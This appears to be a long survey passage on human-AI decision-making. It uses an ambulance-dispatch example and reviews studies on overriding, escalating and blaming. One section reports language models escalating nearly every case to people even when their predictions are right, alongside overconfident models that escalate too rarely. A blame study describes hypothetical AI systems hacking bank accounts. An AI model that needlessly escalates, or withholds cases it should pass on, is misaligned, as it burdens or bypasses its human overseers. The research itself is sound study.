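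That calculation optimistically assumes that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the cause of the conflict. If the supervisor just repeats the recommendation from the same outdated screen, the call adds two minutes' delay without changing the decision, and the patient would have been better off if the dispatcher had complied at once. To be useful, the supervisor needs either independent information or a willingness to believe the dispatcher.

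*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies when a small language model should escalate a task it is working on to a larger, more expensive model that can also make mistakes. Ignoring the cost of the remaining work, the small model should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below the larger model's reliability minus the ratio of the handover's cost to an error's cost. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and a handover costs 4% as much as an error, the threshold is 0.86. This rule ignores the value of waiting for more evidence, which may resolve the doubt at a lower cost than a handover. Shaikh's full solution includes that value. Similarly, the dispatcher might wait for a crew to drive past A before calling the supervisor.

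Shaikh assumes that the larger model's reliability doesn't depend on what the smaller model has seen. This assumption fails for an operator with local knowledge, because the supervisor's answer may depend almost entirely on whether the operator passes on the radio message. Shaikh also assumes that successive pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the smaller model will succeed, and calls this an idealisation. Two radio messages that repeat the same rumour would violate this second assumption.

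The longer the wait, the narrower the range of q in which asking is best. With the perfect supervisor and a four-minute wait, which adds a loss of 8, asking is best only for q between 0.08 and 0.2. Beyond about four and a half minutes, it is never best. If the patient is deteriorating, each minute does more harm and the limit comes sooner. Minutes already lost shouldn't count, though, since no decision can recover them. A dispatcher on hold has to judge how much longer the answer will take, and if nobody seems to be coming after a long silence, the dispatcher should stop waiting and act. A service could set a time limit after which the operator may decide alone.

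Operators may also be overconfident. Suppose a dispatcher says A is certainly shut, but such claims are true only half the time. The expected loss is 5 from overriding, 50 from following the recommendation and 4 from asking the perfect supervisor. Even this dispatcher should be free to override if the only alternative is to comply, though asking first is slightly better. With a perfect supervisor and a two-minute wait, overriding and then notifying the supervisor does less harm than asking permission first if more than 60% of such claims are true.

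This tolerance depends on how the loss from a needless override compares with the loss from following bad advice. If the first were 100 and the second only 10, the same dispatcher would cause an expected loss of 50 by overriding and 5 by following. The service would then have good reason to require permission for overrides, however confident its dispatchers sounded.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when someone uses the threshold that would be right if confidence were accurate, expected cost rises with any systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. Shaikh ties the excess cost of a handover policy to the same kind of error, and regards "confidently wrong" predictions as the policy's main weakness. A deployer can measure how often its operators are right when they claim to be certain, provided that it records the hospital's actual status as well as what the dispatcher reported.

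### What the operator knows and the software does not

The threshold rule depends on a good estimate of q, and the operator has to take the recommendation into account when estimating it. That is hard if the operator doesn't know what information the software has already used.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's using only their confidence levels. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each gives a calibrated probability, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A fixed rule for combining the two probabilities into one answer is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party only if it defers to the same party every time, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the two probabilities can therefore do worse than the less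 accurate party, and so can trusting whoever is more confident.

An operator who is 95% sure can still be wrong to override the software. A dispatcher may be right in 95% of the cases where they feel that sure, yet usually wrong in the few where the software strongly disagrees. This problem doesn't arise for someone who is certain and calibrated, because they are right whatever the software recommends. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

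This result fits the distinction between an unavailable option and a disagreement of judgement. A dispatcher who knows that A is shut is close to the exception, though no dispatcher is literally certain, while one who prefers B on a hunch is not. The result doesn't contradict the threshold of 0.09, because q already includes whatever the recommendation reveals, whereas Peng and colleagues assume that nobody knows how the two parties' errors are related. They also treat both kinds of mistake as equally serious, and their guarantee covers the worst possible case, so a rule that doesn't meet it may still work well in most services.

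More can be guaranteed if the person and the AI tend to err in different cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when their errors are negatively correlated, the person can use strategies sure to improve expected results, even without knowing exactly how good each source is. Dispatchers and their software might come close to this condition if the dispatchers hear about sudden closures and the software tracks beds across the city. If both rely on the same hospital list, they will tend to be wrong in the same cases.

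Advice can also be harmful when it rests on information the person already has. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who has private information and receives an AI signal. A perfectly rational person is never worse off for receiving the signal, because they can ignore it. But people often treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect.

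Suppose the dispatcher starts out thinking that A is as likely to be open as shut. The hospital's latest entry makes "open" four times as likely as "shut", so q falls to 0.2. That is still above the threshold of 0.09, so the dispatcher should choose B. The software then recommends A, based only on that entry. If the dispatcher counts the recommendation as new evidence, "open" seems sixteen times as likely as "shut", and q falls to about 0.06. That is below the threshold, so the dispatcher sends the ambulance to A, even though B is still the better choice.

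Amin and colleagues find that the effect of AI advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, advice helps even a person who double-counts the shared information. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI does harm, while advice from a strong one helps. With a large overlap, the person does better without advice until the AI is good enough to decide alone. They predict that automation will eventually become the best option in every case if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

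The prediction is about average losses over many decisions. Software could choose hospitals better than dispatchers on average and still send patients to an entrance that shut ten minutes ago. A larger model won't fix that if nobody enters the closure into the system. The framework also omits penalties, waiting and supervisors. Its main practical lesson for a dispatcher is to find out where the recommendation came from before treating it as confirmation.

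### When software should recommend at all

If a recommendation makes people comply against their better judgement, the designer could recommend less often. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the person and the software each have half of the relevant information, and the outcome is bad when their two risk readings add up to more than 1. With the ambulance losses of 100 and 10, software that decided alone would take the cautious option whenever its own reading exceeded 0.09. Software that only advises should recommend caution when its reading exceeds 0.5, even if the person feels no extra pressure to comply. A warning at every reading above 0.09 would appear nearly all the time and give the person very little information, so the best recommendation is not always what the software would do itself.

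People who face a penalty for wrongly overriding a cautious recommendation follow it too often, so the software should give it even less often. McLaughlin and Spiess's general proof of this covers only small penalties and relies on several assumptions about the information, including that the person's information and the software's are unrelated apart from the context both can see.

They also consider letting the software answer "don't know". If that answer carries no penalty for the person, a designer can always find a policy that does at least as well on average as the person alone or the software alone. In the example without penalties, the best policy gives a recommendation for the lowest and highest thirds of risk readings and none for the middle third. Where the software displays a risk score, they suggest hiding middling scores. This removes information, so it would be purely harmful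 if people felt no pressure to comply. When they do feel such pressure, the gain in independent judgement can outweigh the loss.

For the ambulance service, this might mean a screen that recommends no hospital when the choice is close or the data are old. But the software would need to track the age of its data, and a system that doesn't will recommend A as if the data were current. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the designer and the decision-maker both know how their information relates to the outcome, and that the decision-maker reads the recommendation correctly. But a dispatcher might take a blank screen to mean that every hospital is full.

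A screen could also show facts without making a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study software that does this by picking out a few details of a case, which leaves people room to add what they know. For instance, it might show that A last updated its status six hours ago. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes near Minneapolis, software that chose up to ten details to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same details every time, and it also did better than showing all 43.

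The simulated readers took the details at face value and didn't ask why the software had chosen them. Guo and Spiess show that a display designed for readers who do ask can work very badly for those who don't. Their main model assumes that the designer and reader want the same thing and start from the same beliefs. They consider the reader's private information only in an extension.

A shortlist is a compromise between giving the operator only facts and giving a single recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who picks her best route from three only 90% of the time, because she sometimes confuses it with the second-best. If a map program offers only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly, even though the program doesn't share her preferences. The model is about people who misjudge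 what they want, so it applies better to disagreements of judgement than to factual errors, such as recommending a closed hospital. Even so, a dispatcher who can pick B from a list of two doesn't have to override the algorithm, and may avoid the penalty for overriding.

### Software that asks a person

Software can also decide when to pass a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was for the case, then let it act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half the time when it was 91%. Either threshold could be right, depending on how harmful errors are and how burdensome escalations are. But a deployer that swapped one model for the other could unknowingly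 change how many cases reach its staff.

Training one model to write out the cost calculation greatly improved its choices, which were then right in essentially every test. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made up its own estimates and its score fell to about 84%. A dispatch system would rarely have an accuracy figure for a closure ten minutes old. The study also treats the recorded human decision as correct, so it can't show what happens when the person who receives the case is mistaken.

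Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, likewise treat human answers as correct. Their method selects which of many AI judgements are worth a human check to test whether an error rate is above or below some level. In simulations it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI, with the largest savings when human checks were neither very cheap nor very expensive. The method would be little use to a dispatcher with one patient and one doubtful hospital, but it could help the ambulance service estimate how often its hospital list is wrong, which would give dispatchers a better starting estimate of q.

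## Experiments on wrong advice and on blame

A threshold rule helps only operators who can tell how much their own information is worth. Experimenters have tested whether people can do this by giving them facts an algorithm lacks or planting errors in its advice. In other experiments, onlookers judge someone who followed or rejected a recommendation, which gives some idea of the penalties an operator might expect.

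### Splitting the difference with an algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected them to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's the same weight every time, whether or not they had such information. The researchers call this naive advice weighting. Participants tended to do this, and it raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

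An invented example shows why giving a software forecast the same weight every time does harm. Software predicts 100 emergency calls for a Saturday night, but the manager planning the shift expects 140 because of a concert that is missing from the software's data. If the manager averages the two figures, the plan covers 120 calls, which is probably too few. There is no concert the following Saturday, but the manager has a hunch that there will be 140 calls again. Averaging now gives a plan that is probably too large. The manager should have relied mostly on their own estimate in the first week and almost entirely on the software's in the second.

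A dispatcher has to choose one hospital, but can average two estimates of q, the probability that hospital A is shut. If the dispatcher has confirmed the closure and puts q at 0.99, while the screen implies 0.02, equal weights give about 0.5. That is far above the 0.09 threshold for choosing hospital B, so the dispatcher still chooses B. If the dispatcher has only a vague feeling that puts q at 0.3, equal weights give 0.16, and the dispatcher overrides for no good reason. With a threshold this low, the errors from averaging would mostly be needless detours. But if fear of blame has raised the threshold to 0.5, a dispatcher who has confirmed the closure and gives the screen 60% of the weight arrives at about 0.41, and sends the patient to a hospital that is almost certainly shut.

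In a second experiment, participants learned which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and their prediction error fell by 25%. This supports the earlier point that a dispatcher is better off knowing that the system has no field for entrances. In the third experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants were encouraged not to average at all and to deviate from the algorithm only because of their private information, and their error fell by 34%.

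*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly proposes that firms ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking them for a forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this produces more accurate predictions when people's estimates contain random error. The shift manager would enter "40 more, for the concert". A dispatch screen could likewise prompt for the new fact ("entrance shut") before the preferred hospital, and then recalculate.

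The information in these experiments improved a forecast but didn't rule out the algorithm's figure. Participants could also adjust the figure as little as they liked, whereas an operator who overrides has to reject the recommendation outright. People may be better at recognising that a closed door rules out a recommendation than at estimating how much a piece of news will change sales.

### Planted errors in medical advice

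*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan, conducted between June and August 2025, that tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch errors in a language model's advice. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, and the group given flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

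The trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. Unlike the dispatcher, who had the radio message, the physicians had no separate fact that contradicted the advice. They had to find the error by thinking through the same case that ChatGPT had supposedly analysed.

The gap between the groups' scores may reflect more than automation bias, although the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a wider gap as a sign of stronger bias. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the doctors given flawed advice could be misled, but they also went without correct suggestions that might have helped. A third group with no access would have separated these effects. A doctor who noticed an error, ignored the suggestion and then failed to find the diagnosis alone would also have lowered the flawed group's score without showing any automation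 bias. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show how much the training helped, only that it didn't remove the difference.

The use of an older model matters less because the researchers chose the errors, and doctors might react similarly to the same errors from a better model. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but that could leave doctors with less practice at spotting them.

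The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the standard breast-imaging scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

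Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The higher figures are for cases with a correct suggestion, so part of each drop may again come from losing that help rather than from being misled. But losing that help can hardly explain scores near 20% among trained radiologists, unless the 12 cases were unusually hard.

As the review points out, these rates do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was artificial. A dispatcher whose software is wrong once in a thousand cases might be less alert than someone who meets an error every few minutes. Experience also helps an expert see more in the same mammogram, but a dispatcher can't know from experience that A shut its entrance ten minutes ago.

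### Do people rely on the software too much or too little?

Other experiments have found the opposite. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, the correlation neglect described earlier. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied fact-checking and again found that people respond too weakly to an AI's predictions, even confident ones, mainly because they overrate the precision of their own information and less because they distrust the AI.

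Both sets of results could be true of the same people. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's reading ought to raise that to 60%, but the radiologist moves only to 40%. In a study that compares each estimate with an ideal one, this would count as too little reliance on the AI. If the patient is healthy, the AI has still pushed the estimate 20 points the wrong way, which would count as harm from wrong advice in a study that plants errors.

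Operators would also show both patterns if they gave the software the same weight in every case. Someone who always gives it half the weight relies on it too much when they know a decisive fact and too little when they don't. If operators behave this way, telling them to trust the system more, or less, will fix one error and worsen the other. They need to recognize which of the two situations they are in, and the experiments on showing people an algorithm's inputs suggest that they can learn to do this.

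Agarwal and his co-authors recommend splitting the work instead. The radiology paper finds that, unless people stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI. Agarwal and Moehring would automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. They found almost no further benefit from having people handle the confident cases with the AI's help.

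This proposal would work badly for sudden closures, because the dispatch system would assign high confidence to its outdated entry and nobody could act on the radio message. It suits tasks where the person and the software work from similar evidence, such as the same scan.

### When language models pass a case to a person

Software could raise the alarm itself if it could detect when it was likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, and found them poor at this. The main tasks involved offensive comments, films, loans and hotel bookings. Each model was shown its own prediction before it acted or escalated, but was not told how serious the consequences of an error or an escalation would be.

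For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the accuracy figure in the prompt to how often the model escalated. They then read off the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
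| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value can exceed 100% because it comes from extending the fitted line. Such a value means that, according to the line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the reverse was true in the GPT-5 family.

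In the ambulance example, the correct threshold for acting on the recommendation was 96%. GPT-5-mini's threshold would be far too low, and with Llama 3.3's, nearly every case would go to a supervisor. But the models' thresholds are averages over loans and hotel bookings, and a model might behave differently when a patient's life is at stake. Six of the models also faced moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They escalated at least 68% of these, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

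DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy by removing the accuracy figure and measuring how often each model escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had when given a figure of 80%, its implied estimate of its own accuracy was about 80%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their implied estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while their true accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, since removing the figure might change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to confidence.

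Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But its implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on offensive comments. A deployer that checked only the overall figures would conclude that the model's implied accuracy was reliable. The same could happen with human operators, so a service that measures how often its dispatchers are right when they feel certain should do so separately for closures, equipment failures and patients' conditions.

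The researchers then told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the correct threshold. Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Longer reasoning without this ratio didn't help either (61.9%), but the two together raised the share to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio alone and to 87.1% with longer reasoning as well. Prompting therefore helped but left many mistakes, and the training mentioned earlier worked much better.

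DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that they tested only yes-or-no predictions, fixed costs and a small number of models. They also tested only doubts that arise from the case information given to the model. No person told a model that its proposed action was impossible.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees

Whether operators act on what they know depends partly on how they expect others to judge them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) studied such judgments in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. According to HealthExec, each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient then suffered harm, and participants judged the doctor's liability.

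When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

In the first comparison, a doctor who accepts the standard advice follows both standard practice and the software, while one who rejects it follows neither. In the second, a doctor who accepts the advice to give an unusual treatment follows only the software, and one who rejects it follows only standard practice. The lack of a clear difference in the second comparison suggests that potential jurors gave the two roughly similar weight. Lawyers had feared that following unusual AI advice would expose doctors to more liability, but given this result, that fear looks exaggerated, at least as far as jurors are concerned.

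The experiment is less encouraging for operators who override. A dispatcher who departs from the recommended hospital usually resembles the doctor who rejects standard advice, because the computer's choice is also the service's normal practice. But the doctors in these scenarios had only their own view of the best treatment, and participants had no proof that the AI was wrong. Stremitzer said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors who strongly believe the AI is mistaken should still not follow it, because rejecting its advice could prevent harm. This is sensible advice for protecting patients, but the experiment gives little reason to think it will protect the doctor if harm occurs anyway.

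Bernstein and colleagues studied how potential jurors judge doctors who disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises the experiment, in which participants considered a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that participants sided with the plaintiff half of the time when the AI had also missed a brain bleed, and notably more often when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist hadn't. Bernstein concluded that AI hurt the radiologist's defence in such cases.

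Support for the plaintiff fell from half to one-third when participants who read that both had missed the bleed were also told the AI's false omission rate, which is how often its all-clear results are wrong. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if a system that rarely misses one had missed it. For an operator who overrode a recommendation, the corresponding figure is how often such recommendations are wrong. An ambulance service that measures the errors in its hospital list would therefore have evidence that could later help its dispatchers, though it might not help the service itself.

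A further experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 by researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall's law school, varied how the radiologist had worked. Mock jurors considered another hypothetical malpractice case, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario. The AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury.

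In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI's alert. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. Nearly 75% of participants who read the first version thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second. Participants may have taken the extra reading as a sign of independent judgement, but the experiment did not test their reasons.

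A dispatcher who calls hospital A before overriding the recommendation might gain similar protection. That would be a good incentive, because the call could also reveal that A is open. But the extra reading in the experiment changed only the verdict, so a rule requiring a second look at the same outdated screen might impress a jury just as much without helping the patient.

Tobia and colleagues found AI advice protective and Bernstein and colleagues found it damaging, but they made different comparisons. Tobia and colleagues compared a doctor who accepted advice with one who rejected it. Bernstein and colleagues compared cases where a doctor disagreed with an AI that proved right to cases where the AI also missed the problem or played no part. In both, the doctor who fared worst had gone against advice that looked sound in hindsight.

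A real trial would also include expert witnesses, cross-examination and deliberation, any of which might change the result. The commentary *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability also influences the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers that create them. An experiment with questions only about the doctor can't show how jurors would divide responsibility among the doctor, hospital and developer.

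### Advice as an excuse

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let onlookers pay to punish real people, rather than asking for opinions about a hypothetical doctor. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice from GPT-4 or from another person, which urged either the selfish or the generous choice, and others read none.

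A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker. The researchers put the punishments into effect for a random tenth of the judges. On average, the judges spent the following amounts:

| Advice | Points spent punishing a selfish choice | Points spent punishing a generous choice |
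|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Urged the selfish choice | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Urged the generous choice | 6.1 | 1.7 |

Selfish people who had followed selfish advice received about a fifth less punishment than those who had received no advice, while those who had ignored generous advice received about 13% more. The source of the advice, AI or a person, had no detectable effect on the punishment.

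An operator who follows a harmful recommendation might therefore expect some leniency, but would still face most of the blame. More surprisingly, people who rejected selfish advice and gave money to charity were punished slightly more than people who gave without any advice. The difference was only 0.3 points out of a possible 20, too small to base a policy on. Still, some onlookers may dislike defiance even when it leads to the better choice, which would have the same effect as the small fixed penalty for every override in the earlier model.

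The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0, where it fell entirely on the decision-maker, to 100, where it fell entirely on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 36 for an AI adviser and 38 for a human one. When the decision-maker had ignored generous advice, it was about 16 for either. So the judges held people slightly more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but weren't willing to pay to punish them more. Leib and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the difference was too small to affect behaviour. They also warn that the responsibility results are exploratory.

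Only a few pounds were at stake in this experiment, and nobody was in physical danger. The judges saw all ten combinations, which may have drawn their attention to the advice, and they couldn't punish the adviser. The decision-makers knew exactly what each option would pay, so the advice could be selfish but not mistaken.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a more serious act, hacking bank accounts to make money. Participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100. When an AI told a person to do the hacking and the person did it, the person scored about 87 and the AI about 57. When the person gave the order and the AI did the hacking, the person again scored about 87 and the AI about 47. Participants did not excuse a person who followed the AI's instruction but must have known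 that the act was wrong. When the AI told the person only to make money and the person thought of hacking, the person scored about 94 and the AI about 26.

Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to scenarios in which a person instructs the AI. Participants then rated the person as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The person's rating fell a lot when they had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the crime by itself, and less when they had ordered the hacking. So onlookers do partly divide blame among the people involved, even though nothing requires them to, but they reduce it less for someone who knew what would happen. An operator who knowingly followed a dangerous recommendation should probably not count on the developer's carelessness to reduce their own blame much.

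The participants were recruited online and rated a fictional crime committed for profit. A dispatcher who obeys a rule has much better motives than a bank hacker, and participants might have been kinder to someone whose job depended on obeying.

How people judge themselves is less clear. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine wanting one phone, buying another on the advice of either a shop assistant or an algorithm on a website, and regretting it. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their own responsibility for the choice at 8.4 on average after the shop assistant's advice and 6.6 after the algorithm's. In a follow-up scenario set a year later, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4.

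If this held for operators, they would feel less responsible for following a machine, while onlookers would hold them slightly more responsible. But the evidence is weak. The researchers excluded all but 38 of the 85 people they recruited. The published numbers of men and women add up to 51, which suggests they were counted before the last round of exclusions. The difference in responsibility was statistically significant only in the second scenario (p = 0.043), and the researchers found no difference in regret, guilt or disappointment. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Leib and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which people felt equally responsible whether a human or an AI had advised them.

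### Did the operator know, or only disagree?

Most of these experiments involve a difference of opinion. The decision-maker rarely has a fact that settles the question:

| Study | What the decision-maker had to go on | Did it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Information the algorithm lacked | No, it only improved the forecast |
| NEJM Clinician, on the trial in Pakistan | Medical training and the details of the case | Only if the doctor recognised the error |
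| *Augmentation or erosion?*, on Dratsch's study | The radiologist's own reading of the image | No |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The case and usually an accuracy figure | No |
| Tobia and colleagues | A professional opinion about treatment | No |
| Medicine@Brown and Penn State, on radiologists | The radiologist's own reading, which was wrong | No |
| Leib and colleagues | The exact payment from each option | Yes, but the advice contained no factual error |
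| Carro and Lagnado | Knowledge that hacking banks is a crime | Yes, but the person always complied |
| Beretta and colleagues | A preference for another phone | No |

None of these experiments tests how people judge an operator who overrides an option they know is unavailable. The bank hacker in Carro and Lagnado's experiment is closest to that operator in what he or she knows, but never refuses. The generous decision-makers in Leib and colleagues' experiment do refuse bad advice, but nothing prevented them from following it. The radiologists who departed from the AI's finding were mistaken, so their treatment by mock jurors is weak evidence of how people would judge a dispatcher who was right about the door but whose patient died on the longer drive.

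The experiments on blame also leave out escalation. Nobody in them calls a supervisor, waits for an answer or receives an order to comply, so they can't show whether asking first protects an operator or whether onlookers blame the operator for the delay.

An experiment with the ambulance case could test both. In different versions, the dispatcher would have confirmed the closure, heard a rumour of it, or merely preferred B, and would then follow the recommendation, override it or call a supervisor. The patient would suffer the same injury in every version. Participants would probably place very little blame on a dispatcher who had confirmed the closure and overrode the recommendation. But people judge decisions by their outcomes, and even generous defiance drew a small penalty, so this expectation is worth testing.

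## Override records from systems in use

The people in these experiments knew researchers were studying them, and most had little at stake. Records from working systems show what people did when a real child, customer or defendant was involved. These records are harder to interpret because usually nobody has controlled when the software is right and when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came close to creating those experimental conditions.

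### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means having the report of abuse or neglect investigated. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home and how likely the hotline is to receive another call about the child. The tool turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child on the call. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval before dropping it.

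The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, including parts of a family's welfare history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. They recalculated each call's score and compared it with the one the worker had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 27,575 records, one for each child on 11,802 calls.

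Workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the capacity to, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose recalculated scores would make screening in mandatory, they screened in 58% before the tool arrived and 71% after.

They didn't follow the tool blindly, though. Among calls displaying a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given that label only because the score was wrong.

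That last difference is modest, and most of the wrongly labelled calls still led to an investigation. Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they screened in calls that should have been labelled mandatory about as often as when the label appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Perhaps workers saw a needless investigation as a safer mistake than a missed case of abuse.

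The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct values in the county records from which the tool drew its inputs. They were practiced at reading those records because they had done the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool displayed a score without explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the records themselves.

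An ordinary override gives researchers little evidence of who was right. A worker who drops a call with a score of 19 may have heard something reassuring or may just have been tired. In Allegheny County, researchers also had a second score that the worker never saw, so they could compare calls that displayed the same score but should have displayed different ones. If workers treated those calls differently, something other than the displayed score must have influenced them.

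The test still has weaknesses. A false zero can only affect a family with something on file, so the fault wasn't random, and workers may have reacted to a long history without realising that the score was wrong. Some inputs also changed as the county learned more, for instance about which adult was the suspected perpetrator, so the recalculated score may include facts that nobody had at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The recalculated score is also only a prediction. Workers who agreed with it had recovered information that the tool had lost, but that doesn't prove they could outperform a working tool.

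The researchers also checked how often the county accepted a family for services after an investigation. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county accepted the family in more than half of the calls with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, but nobody knows how many of the calls they dropped would also have led to services if investigated.

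The Allegheny workers are like a dispatcher who can check hospital A's own status page when the dispatch screen looks wrong. A dispatcher who has heard about a closure on the radio is in a somewhat different position, because the closure may not be in any record yet.

### Overrides that lost money or time

In other workplaces, overrides have done harm on average. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by just under 6%. But merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products.

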